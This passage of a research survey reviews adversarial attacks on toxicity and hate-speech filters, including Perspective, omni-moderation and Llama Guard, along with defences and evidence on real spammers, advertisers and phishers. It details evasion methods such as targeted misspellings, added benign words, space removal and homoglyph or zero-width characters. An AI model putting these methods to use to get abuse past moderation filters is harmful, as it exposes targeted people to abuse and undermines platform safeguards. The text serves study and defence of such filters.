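3. Train a second network on the results, so that it learns to predict HotFlip's choices directly from the text.
4. Use this second network to alter new comments until the substitute no longer classifies them as toxic, then send them to Perspective.

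HotFlip has to estimate the effect of a change that can't be made gradually. It represents each character as a row of switches, one per possible character, with only one switched on. Replacing character a with character b at position i turns one switch off and another on, so the estimated rise in the loss L is

∂L/∂xᵢᵇ − ∂L/∂xᵢᵃ.

The program computes this for every position and every replacement and takes the largest value. Repeating the search for each edit is slow. The imitating network was 19 to 39 times faster than the main versions of HotFlip. It fooled the substitute with about five replacements per comment, compared with 56 when replacements were random.

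The researchers then altered 136 randomly chosen toxic comments. Perspective's average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments moved out of the "toxic" band. In one example, changing "sucks" to "xuxks" lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.22.

The 42% is a success rate on a random sample, which the 2017 study lacked. But it includes comments that only dropped from toxic to uncertain. Gil and colleagues counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, scores below 0.3 as non-toxic and the rest as uncertain, and they don't say how many comments fell below 0.3. A publisher that sent every comment scoring above 0.5 to a moderator would still have caught some of the uncertain ones.

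People were much harder to fool than Perspective. Five annotators judged altered toxic comments to be toxic 87.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for unaltered ones. The altered comments they saw came from a slightly different version of the attack, which needed more replacements on average, so this test was probably at least as hard as one using the comments sent to Perspective.

### An attempt to correct negation

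In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) returned to the nine phrases from 2017 and found that Perspective still gave high scores to insults with "not" in front. They built a wrapper, a program that splits up a comment, sends the parts to Perspective and recalculates the score. The best versions treat "not" as a logical reversal.

For the negated "idiot" sentence, the wrapper works like this:

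| Part | Words | Perspective's score | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Climate change is happening and it is" | 7 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| "not changing" | 2 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| "in our favor. If you think differently you are" | 9 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| "not an idiot" | 3 | 0.932 | 0.068 |

If a negated part scores above 0.5, the wrapper subtracts its score from 1. It leaves the score for "not changing" as it is, because reversing a low score would make a harmless phrase look toxic. It then averages the parts' scores, weighted by word count. The result here is about 0.09 (the paper reports 0.107), while Perspective gave the whole sentence 0.8.

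The main test used 800 comments from two collections published by Jigsaw, with "not" inserted before the most toxic words. A score below 0.5 counted as correct, and Perspective alone got 0.3% of the comments right. The wrapper got 82% right on one collection and 87% on the other. A version that estimated the weights from Perspective's scores got 84% and 86%. Replacing negated words with their antonyms got only 37% to 42% right, partly because swear words often have no antonym.

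Every comment in this test contained an inserted "not", and the correct answer was always "non-toxic", so a program that labeled everything non-toxic would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show how often the wrapper would let real abuse through. Alexiou and Mertoguno acknowledge that some of the comments still contained other highly toxic words.

Averaging by length could also create a new way to evade the filter. An abuser would only need to add a long, polite clause with a "not" at the start. If the "not" splits the comment into a four-word insult that scores 0.95 and twelve harmless words that score 0.05, the wrapper's result is 0.275.

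### Why the tests are hard to repeat

Jigsaw retrained Perspective many times, often without announcing it. Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano noticed this during their study. Between February and September 2017, scores for the original insults rose, while scores for the negated versions fell but mostly stayed above 50%.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on a much larger scale by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts. Researchers use this collection of about 100,000 text fragments to test whether language models produce abuse. Perspective scored 21,744 of the fragments above 0.5 in 2020, but only 11,676 of the same fragments above 0.5 in February 2023. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The score for a fragment with a slang spelling of a swear word rose from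 0.21 to 0.91, so the newer model may have handled at least some unusual spellings better.

Rescoring also changed comparisons between language models. In a public ranking of 37 models by how often they produced toxic text, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its text had not changed. The ranking was only about six months old. Pozzobon and colleagues note that Perspective's operators said they could not announce every update, and users could not call an earlier version.

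Attack results from different years are hard to compare because Perspective's model changes. If "idiiot" scores 20% one year and 80% another, the filter may have become more robust, or it may be giving higher scores to everything. Researchers can partly solve this by scoring the original and altered comments on the same day and publishing the date, but nobody can run a new attack on the February 2017 model.

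Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They found that researchers throughout the field had used its scores to label training data, filter text for language models and then grade the resulting models, so an error at one stage could be counted as correct at the next. They add that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

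Jigsaw says in *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* that more than 1,000 partners have used the service, almost two billion times a day. In its closure notice, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is ending the service because advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind and because it is turning to new challenges. The company is not offering to help users move to another service.

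To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections. They have also asked Jigsaw to publish the models. Unless Jigsaw does, researchers will be able to look up old scores after 31 December but not test how Perspective scores a new misspelling.

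## Controlled experiments on text classifiers and their defences

Results from Perspective are hard to compare because Jigsaw kept changing the model. In a controlled experiment, researchers keep the classifier fixed, use a program to alter many texts by the same rules, and count how many of the altered texts it misclassifies. They can then add a defence and repeat the test on the same texts.

### Finding the important words and misspelling them

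*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced a program called DeepWordBug, and Li and colleagues introduced TextBugger later the same year. Both programs can work from the classifier's scores alone. They first hide or remove each word in turn and measure how much the score changes. They then misspell the words that changed the score most, using small edits that should leave the text readable.

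Suppose a filter gives "Your plan is clumsy and rushed" a rudeness score of 0.80 and flags anything above 0.50. The scores in this example are invented.

| Hidden word | Score without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Your | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| plan | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.80 | 0 |
| clumsy | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| and | 0.80 | 0 |
| rushed | 0.68 | 0.12 |

The program starts with "clumsy" and tries "clmsy" (score 0.44), "clusmy" (0.36) and "c1umsy" (0.40). It keeps "clusmy" and stops, because 0.36 is below the limit. If the score were still too high, the program would misspell "rushed" next. The search takes ten queries: one for the original sentence, six for the hidden words and three for the misspellings.

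TextBugger works much like this, and also tries replacing the word with a similar one. It gives up if the altered text fails the similarity requirement mentioned earlier. In longer texts it ranks the sentences first, which saves queries. DeepWordBug is cruder. It works down the list of important words, without comparing misspellings, until it has used up a fixed number of edits.

Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug on eight collections of news, reviews, spam and other texts, with up to 30 edits per text. On average, a word-level network lost 68% of its original accuracy and a character-level network lost 48%. With the same number of edits to randomly chosen words, they lost 7% and 11%. The kind of misspelling hardly mattered for the word-level network, which turns nearly all misspellings into the same "unknown" entry.

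The news items averaged 41 words, so with thirty edits the attack could misspell almost three-quarters of the words in an average item. Surprisingly, random edits on that scale lowered the word-level network's accuracy on news only from 90.5% to 89.3%, while chosen edits lowered it to 21.3%.

Choosing words by their gradients worked much worse than choosing them by hiding each one, even though computing gradients requires full access to the network. This is probably because a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a word with "unknown" is a large change.

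### Missing spaces and the word "love"

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from earlier research, two that read characters and five that read whole words. The attacks followed fixed rules and didn't use the detectors' scores. One swapped two inner letters in each word, one split words with a space, one removed every space, and one added 10 to 50 common words to the end. The most effective attack removed every space and added the word "love".

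The table gives F1 scores for hateful comments, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the detector caught nothing.

| Alteration | Two character-level detectors | Five word-level detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43 to 0.76 |
| Typos | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.23 to 0.40 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 | 0.04 to 0.43 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Common words added | 0.48 to 0.50 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
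| Spaces removed, "love" added | 0.52 to 0.55 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Without spaces, a whole comment becomes one long string, which a word-level detector reduces to a single "unknown" token, so every comment gets the same score. Adding "love" supplies one familiar word, which the detector associates with harmless comments. Adding it to the unspaced comments changed the character-level detectors' scores by at most 0.02.

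Gröndahl and colleagues conclude that character-level models resist these attacks better. Their evidence is convincing for missing spaces, where the mechanism is clear, but weaker for typos and added words, because the character-level detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments and the word-level ones on tweets. Training data clearly mattered, because two word-level detectors with the same design but trained on different tweets scored 0.64 and 0.18 after the researchers added common words.

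Added words can also mislead a classifier that weighs all the words against each other, because it treats a friendly sentence as if it cancelled an insult. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest looking only for hateful material and ignoring the rest, perhaps with keyword lists. Keywords would cause false alarms, since people also swear in friendly messages. Inserting a swear word into "I love you" raised Perspective's score from 0.02 to 0.77.

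The team also retested the misspellings from the first Perspective test. The nine altered phrases averaged 0.72, up from 0.14 in 2017, so the service had improved on those examples. Removing the spaces and adding "love" still brought all nine below 0.40.

### Preparing an attack without querying the filter

In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2020), Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos designed an attack that doesn't need the filter's scores, which someone posting abuse usually can't see. They trained a simple classifier on 1.8 million public comments with toxicity labels and listed the 50,000 words it associated most strongly with toxicity. Their program altered any listed word in a comment by scrambling its inner letters, substituting similar-looking characters or replacing it with a close misspelling. It also copied harmless phrases from the comment and added them to the end.

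The measure here is recall, the share of toxic comments that a classifier catches.

| Classifier | Wikipedia comments, before and after | Tweets, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (adds up word weights) | 82% → 34% | 62% → 25% |
| Network using fastText | 90% → 49% | 63% → 35% |
| Network using ELMo | 89% → 57% | 60% → 35% |
| BERT | 91% → 60% | 72% → 34% |

The article's introduction gives the loss as nearly 50% in some cases, and its abstract gives it as more than 50%. Both figures are relative losses, which ranged from 35% to 60% in the table. The neural networks could all represent unfamiliar words, including misspellings, but this didn't protect them.

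Altered letters caused most of the drop in recall. On the Wikipedia comments, they alone cut BERT's recall by 33%, compared with 4% for the added phrases alone, because misspelling an insult removes evidence of toxicity that extra words only dilute.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

Unlike typos, some changes to text barely change how it looks. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, assigns 97 to the Latin letter "a" and 1072 to a Cyrillic letter that looks the same. Such pairs are called homoglyphs. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) points out that how closely they match depends on the font.

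Boucher and colleagues turned this into a general attack in their 2021 paper "Bad Characters". According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which reused the method, it makes four kinds of change:

- It replaces letters with homoglyphs.
- It inserts characters that have no width on screen. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identified 24 characters that an attacker could use this way.
- It stores letters in the wrong order and adds direction marks, which Unicode provides for scripts such as Arabic, so that the screen shows them in the right order.
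- It adds unwanted letters followed by control characters that delete them from view.

A person sees the original sentence, but the filter receives different characters, which disrupt its tokens much as a visible typo does. The attack chooses where to make the changes by trying many combinations, keeping those that most lower the score for the correct category, and recombining them. It stays within a set limit on the total number of changes.

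Similar-looking and zero-width characters are closer than typos to the invisible changes made to image files, and they can be just as damaging. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which such characters lowered a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%.

### Testing newer filters

HateBench (Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well filters catch hate speech written by language models, including text that an attacker has altered. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the attacks on Perspective, OpenAI's omni-moderation service and TweetHate, an open model.

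Becker and colleagues found a flaw in the original test. Shen and colleagues had chosen its 120 hateful texts using a lower threshold for OpenAI's older filter than they used to judge the attacks. The sample therefore included borderline texts, six of which the filter classified as harmless before any alteration. Becker and colleagues suspect that this inflated the attacks' success rates. They drew another 120 texts at random from those the filters caught. Success rates on Perspective and TweetHate fell in nearly every case. The table gives the results for the new sample.

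| Attack | What it changes | Perspective | omni-moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 71.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| TextBugger | Characters and words | 76.7% | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| PWWS | Words | 84.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| TextFooler | Words | 88.3% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| Paraphrase | Whole sentences | 79.8% | 91.5% | 79.8% |

With 120 texts, each figure could easily be off by several percentage points, so the small differences between filters in the first row mean little. Across Becker and colleagues' three samples, the character-level attack succeeded 67% to 79% of the time. Replacing words worked better, but it sometimes changed the word that named the targeted group, so the text no longer expressed the same abuse.

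OpenAI's newer filter was slightly harder to fool than its predecessor, by about five percentage points on average. The character-level attack's success rate on the original sample fell from 72.8% to 71.1%, a difference of two texts.

These rates are for texts that the filters had caught before the attack. The filters also missed many unaltered texts, especially those that people had written. Perspective's F1 score was 0.82 on the machine-written collection and 0.48 on a collection of human-written comments.

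DeepWordBug needed 87 to 111 queries per text on average, which would take about one and a half to two minutes at Perspective's free limit of one request per second. An attacker can avoid this delay by training a copy of the filter and preparing the text on the copy. In tests of this method with word replacements, 21% to 52% of attempts fooled the real filter on the first try. But training the copy took thousands of texts labelled by the real filter, so the method mainly suits someone who plans to post a lot.

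### Whether people can still read the altered text

An attack on a filter works only if the altered text still conveys the abuse. Li and colleagues reported that human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of TextBugger's altered texts. Gröndahl and colleagues did not test readers, but acknowledged that removing every space makes a comment noticeably harder to read. They argued that an abuser would accept this as long as the target could work out the message.

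Kurita and colleagues asked ten English speakers to rate 200 comments for toxicity. No one saw both the original and the altered version of a comment, and two people rated each version. The original got the higher rating 14% of the time, and the difference between versions was not statistically significant at the 1% level. This suggests that the alterations didn't make the comments seem less toxic, but the test wasn't very sensitive. Half the comments were harmless, so altering them could hardly make them seem less toxic, and a 1% level makes modest differences hard to detect.

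For each combination of attack and filter, Becker and colleagues judged for themselves whether ten successful texts were still as hateful as the originals. For the character-level attack, eight or nine out of ten were. If that held for all the texts, more than half of the hate speech that omni-moderation had caught would get through with its meaning intact. But with only ten texts, a result of eight out of ten means the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

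### Correcting spelling and normalising characters

The simplest defence is to repair the text before classifying it. Gröndahl and colleagues ran altered comments through an off-the-shelf spelling corrector. The results depended heavily on the detector:

| Detector | Unaltered | With typos | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Word-level, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
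| Word-level, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

A corrector can't repair a misspelling that is also a real word. Kurita and colleagues give the example of "duck", which is harmless in most sentences but can stand in for a swear word. Only the context shows which is meant. A corrector can also damage slang, names and dialect in ordinary comments. The scores above don't measure this damage because they come from deliberately misspelled text.

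Digits that stand in for letters are easier to deal with because a program can change them back, as Gröndahl and colleagues suggest doing. But a careless program would also alter prices and dates.

Unicode normalisation does a similar job for look-alike and invisible characters. A program deletes the invisible characters and replaces each look-alike with a standard letter. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) notes that the Unicode Consortium publishes lists for this purpose, one of characters meant to look identical and another of characters that people commonly confuse. The classifier then receives the plain text again, so normalisation probably takes the fewest resources of any effective defence against these changes.

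Normalisation can damage legitimate text. Some invisible characters have a proper use, such as keeping apart two letters that would otherwise join, so deleting them would change correctly written text in some languages. Replacing every Cyrillic "a" with a Latin one would corrupt Russian. A filter could limit replacements to words that mix scripts, but it would then miss words written entirely in look-alikes. Normalisation also doesn't correct ordinary typos.

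### Models that read characters

Gröndahl and colleagues trained their character-level detectors on text without spaces, which made attacks on spacing useless. Removing the spaces lowered the F1 score by at most 0.03. Word-level detectors can't use this defence because they need spaces to find the words.

The evidence on typos is less consistent. Random typos hurt Gröndahl and colleagues' character-level detectors less than their word-level ones. Gao and colleagues found the same for typos aimed at important words, but their character-level network still lost nearly half its accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues, however, found the whole-word model more robust when an attacker picked the misspellings.

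Kurita and colleagues scrambled words in ordinary text and trained a network to recover the originals from the letters and the surrounding sentence. They then built a toxicity classifier on top of that network. With altered letters alone, the classifier caught 64% of toxic Wikipedia comments, slightly more than the 61% BERT caught. With added phrases alone, it caught 81%, fewer than BERT's 88%.

### Training on altered text

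Adversarial training works for text much as it does for images, except that researchers usually add altered texts once, before training, instead of attacking the network afresh at each step. Gröndahl and colleagues doubled their training data this way. It restored most of the detectors' performance against typos, and nearly all of it against digits in place of letters, which follow a predictable pattern. It did almost nothing to help word-level detectors with missing spaces, because each comment without spaces is a new string that memorised examples don't cover.

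Kurita and colleagues also measured how much the defences hurt performance on ordinary comments. In their results for Wikipedia comments below, "combined" is the average of the scores from BERT and the letter-and-context classifier.

| Classifier | Recall on altered text, ordinary training | Recall on altered text, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60% | 77% |
| Letters and context | 60% | 73% |
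| Combined | 73% | 80% |

BERT's recall on unaltered comments fell only from 91% to 90%, but its F1 score fell from 0.685 to 0.653. This implies that about 49 in every 100 comments it flagged were harmless, up from 45. The combined classifier without adversarial training also caught more abuse partly by flagging more comments overall, and its F1 score on altered text was no better than BERT's.

The altered training texts used the same word list and kinds of edit as the test. Kurita and colleagues call this a major limitation, because an attacker can easily change the list. Even with that advantage, the defence helped less on tweets, where BERT's recall rose from 34% to 45%, still far below the 72% it reached on unaltered tweets.

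### Rewriting a comment before scoring it

In December 2025, Chai and colleagues proposed a defence that doesn't depend on knowing the attacker's edits. A language model rewrites the incoming comment several times while keeping its meaning. A detector scores the comment and every rewrite, and the system averages the scores.

Suppose a misspelled insult scores 0.20, and four rewrites with normal spelling score 0.85, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90 because they don't contain the misspelling that lowered the original's score. The average of all five scores is 0.70, so a filter that uses the average and has a limit of 0.50 would flag the comment.

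The full system uses several detectors and learns how much weight to give each score. At first, it gives more weight to rewrites on which the detectors agree and to detectors whose scores vary little between rewrites. Chai and colleagues report that the system classified hate speech, rumours and extremist text more accurately under attack. They also prove a minimum probability of catching an altered comment, which rises with the number of rewrites. The proof assumes that the rewrites keep the meaning and that the detector generally works on plainly written text.

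Both assumptions can fail. Language models often refuse to write abuse or tone it down. In Becker and colleagues' check, only three of ten paraphrases that got past Perspective were still as hateful as the original. That figure exaggerates the problem, because milder paraphrases are more likely to get past a filter. Even so, a defence that softens abuse before scoring it would help the abuser.

The system also needs more computation, because three detectors each score the original comment and its four rewrites. That makes 15 scores per comment, plus the language model's time. A large platform might use the system only for comments that a faster filter can't classify confidently, though a successful attack could make a comment look clearly harmless to that filter and so bypass the system.

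### Switching off part of the network

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tried to find the parts of a classifier that an attack exploits. BERT and RoBERTa each contain 144 attention heads, components that let the network combine information from different words. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and checked whether the network then classified more of the altered comments correctly.

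Each network was trained on two collections of text. Jigsaw's collection contains comments written by people, many of them openly rude. ToxiGen contains statements that a language model generated about minority groups, and their hostility is often subtle. The attack had full access to the network and replaced whole tokens instead of single letters, which reduced accuracy on the altered texts to almost zero.

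| Network and collection | One head off | Two heads off | Adversarial training | Training on stored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 50.5% | 66.0% | 42.7% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 70.6% | 73.1% | 69.0% | 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 23.8% | 29.1% | 35.0% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 23.6% | 29.8% | 38.7% | 58.9% |

The largest gain from switching off one head was 70.4 percentage points, for RoBERTa on Jigsaw. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference between datasets to how the classifying is divided among each network's heads. On Jigsaw, where single words often mark a text as abusive, one head did much of the classifying and the attack worked largely through it. On ToxiGen, the classifying was spread across many heads, so switching off one or two reduced the vulnerability less.

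Switching off two heads lowered clean accuracy on Jigsaw by just 0.2 to 0.6 points. This understates the harm, because only 7.9% of the comments were toxic and a program that never flagged anything would have been 92% accurate. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, switching off the main head alone lowered accuracy by 5.0 points for BERT and 11.6 for RoBERTa. On a set that was 90% toxic, switching off two heads lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 36.9 points. The main head evidently helps the network recognise abuse, and the filter misses more of it when that head is off.

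Much of the 70.4-point recovery in accuracy probably came from fewer false alarms rather than from catching disguised abuse. The attack made harmless comments look toxic as well as making toxic ones look harmless. RoBERTa's 2,415 successfully altered Jigsaw comments came from a set with only 583 toxic ones, so at least 76% of them were harmless. A filter that flagged nothing would therefore have scored at least 76%, better than any defence in that row.

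The researchers also tested the modified networks on attacks made against the original ones. An attacker who knew about the missing heads could attack the modified network directly, as others have done with many image defences.

### Filters built on large language models

Large language models are trained on vast amounts of misspelled text, so they might classify it correctly. On unaltered text, they can match dedicated filters. When Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label the original HateBench texts, its F1 score was 0.865, about the same as the 0.864 of the best dedicated detector in the original study.

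Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested Llama Guard 2, a safety filter that Meta built on a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy on ToxiGen was 69.2% before the attack, which succeeded 80.5% of the time. Switching off one attention head recovered 37.3 percentage points, but the researchers did not measure how this affected performance on unaltered text.

Attacks prepared on BERT and RoBERTa transferred to Llama Guard 2 only 8% to 15% of the time on ToxiGen, which the paper's main text describes as negligible. But the rate was 31% to 42% for toxic statements alone, the ones an abuser would want to get through.

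A filter also has to cover the right kind of abuse. Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of Jigsaw's toxic comments before anyone altered them, because its safety categories don't include ordinary rudeness.

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models recognise many look-alike characters but fail on some that people read easily. That study tested models on individual characters and did not involve abuse filters. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) tested moderation in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* and found that thirteen systems flagged less than 1% of altered harmful texts that people recognised more than 86% of the time.

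## What attackers are observed to do

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. The longest record of people trying to fool classifiers for their own gain comes from email spam.

### Email spam

Some of the tricks that researchers tried on Perspective in 2017 were common in spam years earlier. Graham-Cumming (2003), who wrote the POPFile spam filter, catalogued examples in which spammers put spaces between the letters of a word, replaced letters with digits, hid random words in a message, or sent a picture with no text.

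Many filters of the time added up word weights, which they learned from how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate email:

score = Σ log(share of spam with the word ÷ share of legitimate email with the word).

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), described adding words typical of legitimate email as one of spammers' most common techniques. For example, a filter might add 2.3 to a message's score for a word found in 10% of spam and 1% of legitimate email, and subtract 0.69 for a word found in 1% of spam and 2% of legitimate email. If the filter blocks anything above zero, a spam message that scores 4 will get through once the spammer adds six words of the second kind.

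It is hard for spammers to know which words to add to get a message past a filter. Graham-Cumming tried two methods on POPFile, which he described in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). Adding random words got only 0.04% of messages through. For the second method, Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), quoting the BBC, reported that he sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words, then trained an "evil" filter on the messages that got through to find the best words to add. This worked, but Graham-Cumming considered it impractical because a real spammer would have to find out which messages had reached someone's inbox.

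In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues analysed spam filtering as a game and assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic. They assigned a penalty to each change in a message and showed how an attacker could efficiently learn enough about a linear filter to construct an attack.

### Misspellings that people write

In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues studied how people alter words in practice by searching 18.3 million texts from nine collections, including tweets, search queries, and comments from Wikipedia, Reddit and news sites. They chose collections with a lot of offensive text because these were likely to contain altered spellings.

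The program Anthro searches for spellings that sound alike. It gives each word a code by keeping the first letters, dropping later vowels and replacing similar consonants with the same digit. It treats symbols such as 0 as the letters they resemble. "Democrats" and "demokRATs" both get the code DE5263. Anthro also limits the number of single-character edits between two spellings, to exclude unrelated words that share a code. It found more than 600,000 altered spellings, counting different capitalisations separately.

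Most of these were probably not attempts to evade a filter. People write "diiirty" for emphasis and "democRATs" as an insult, and some of the spellings must be ordinary typos. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of such spellings, counts them whether or not they fool a classifier.

Le and colleagues also checked whether laboratory attacks produce misspellings that people use. They had each attack program alter more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for the altered spellings in 34 million news comments. For five common offensive words, they also counted the altered spellings that at least 50 people had used on Reddit.

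| Program | Found in news comments | Found on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.27% | 0 of 31 |
| TextBugger | 7.1% | 126 of 244 |
| Anthro | 55.7% | 266 of 323 |

Anthro has an advantage here because it copies spellings that people have written. The low figures for the other two programs matter more because they suggest that many laboratory tests use misspellings that a filter will rarely receive. Human spellings were also harder to correct. When Le and colleagues normalised the characters and ran a spelling corrector before the classifier, attacks with Anthro's spellings still succeeded 73.7% of the time on average, compared with 66.3% for TextBugger and at most 4% for DeepWordBug.

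Some people replace a word entirely, for example by writing "unalive" for "kill", a practice known as algospeak. Anthro would miss these substitutes because they don't sound like the original word, and a spelling corrector would leave them unchanged because they aren't misspelled.

### Altered images in illicit advertising

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, studied advertisers who disguised both words and pictures. The advertisers used pornographic images to promote sexual apps, gambling sites and other products on the Chinese forum site Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo, which both ban explicit content. Between March and August 2018, the researchers downloaded 4,042,698 images, about 94% from Tieba and the rest from Weibo comments.

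The researchers' program first looked for images containing text or a QR code, because an advertisement needs contact details. It then located each person in the picture and checked that area for sexual content, so changes elsewhere in the image had less effect. Finally, it ran the image through four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the image if at least one failed to flag it. This left 4,353 images, or about one in 930.

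In a test on 250 disguised advertisements and 250 other images, the program found 85% of the disguised advertisements, and 91% of the images it flagged were disguised advertisements. The 91% figure may have been lower for the full collection, where such advertisements were rare.

| Change to the image | Number of images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covered areas | 1,517 | 34.8% |
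| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlay | 46 | 1.0% |

The shares total more than 100% because many advertisers combined several changes. All the changes are easy to see, but the advertisers only needed viewers to recognise what the picture showed.

In the study by Yuan and colleagues, 35.6% of the images got past all four detectors. Each detector caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of them. These rates understate how well the detectors work, because the study left out every image that all four caught. Yuan and colleagues also altered ordinary pornographic images themselves. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees made it harder for Google's and Yahoo's detectors to recognise, while rotating it by 90 degrees made little difference, which an advertiser could discover by trying a few angles.

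The advertisers also disguised contact details. They called the messaging app QQ "penguin", after its icon, and wrote WeChat as "vx", from the sound of its Chinese name. A common open-source scanner could not read 595 of 1,430 QR codes on Baidu Tieba, but those 595 still worked in WeChat, the app customers were likely to use.

Yuan and colleagues then looked for images with nearly invisible changes, like those in laboratory attacks, and found none that had got past all four detectors. To test their search program, they made 200 adversarial examples with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the program caught 196. The search could have missed an image that an advertiser had optimised against a single detector, because such an image often fails against other detectors.

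The advertisers seem to have relied mainly on volume. In the largest campaign, 1,314 accounts posted 1,325 images, of which 1,238 were variants of a single picture. By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts in the study.

These advertisers had an unusually strong reason to disguise their pictures because China censors explicit content strictly. In a small check of Twitter, Yuan and colleagues found only six such images among 80,000.

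### The dispute over gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers in general prefer simple tricks and educated guesses, because these take little effort and often work. The team included employees of Meta and the security company Norton.

Their main evidence comes from a commercial detector that examines screenshots of web pages for signs of phishing, such as a copied company logo. In July 2022, it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and could not confidently classify 9,174 of them. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages they discarded looked unlike the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

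Among the 100 phishing pages, the most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name, and 13 had no logo. None of these methods requires computing a gradient, and phishers had used some of them for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Teams could submit as many pages as they liked and see the scores, and ties went to the team with fewer queries. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The first and third teams relied on their knowledge of web pages. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the two winners finished on day 42, so the number of queries was a poor guide to how long an attack took. Calendar days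 are also only a rough guide, because nobody recorded the hours worked.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar argument about malware. He said that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale. Researcher Battista Biggio replied that automated searches can still reveal blind spots in complex systems, and that fixing these makes attacks harder. Berlin's argument was about mass attacks and applies less well to someone who needs to succeed only once.

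A more serious weakness of the phishing evidence is that Apruzzese and colleagues drew their sample from pages the detector was uncertain about, where the most successful attacks were least likely to appear. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, report that a commercial detector of this kind blocks pages that score high, lets through pages that score low, and sends only those in between to human reviewers. An attacker who optimises a page successfully will push its score low, so the page never reaches the reviewers.

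Even when reviewers have an altered page, they usually can't tell how the attacker made it. When discussing whether real attackers compute gradients in a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said, "We cannot prove it (yet)." In their conference poster, they called for forensic methods that could settle the question.

Attackers can also automate a search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, much as Square Attack does with images. Evidence that criminals don't compute gradients therefore doesn't show whether they search systematically.

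More recent statements add little new evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier claim by Apruzzese and others that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors.

The argument about the effort these attacks require may be the first part to go out of date, because AI agents can already break some published image defences. However, those agents had code that an outsider attacking a company's filter would lack. ReliaQuest's *How AI Is Used in Practice* reports that AI helped less capable attackers use techniques that once took more time or skill. ReliaQuest sells security services, and its account concerns cybercrime in general, so it only weakly supports predictions about adversarial examples.

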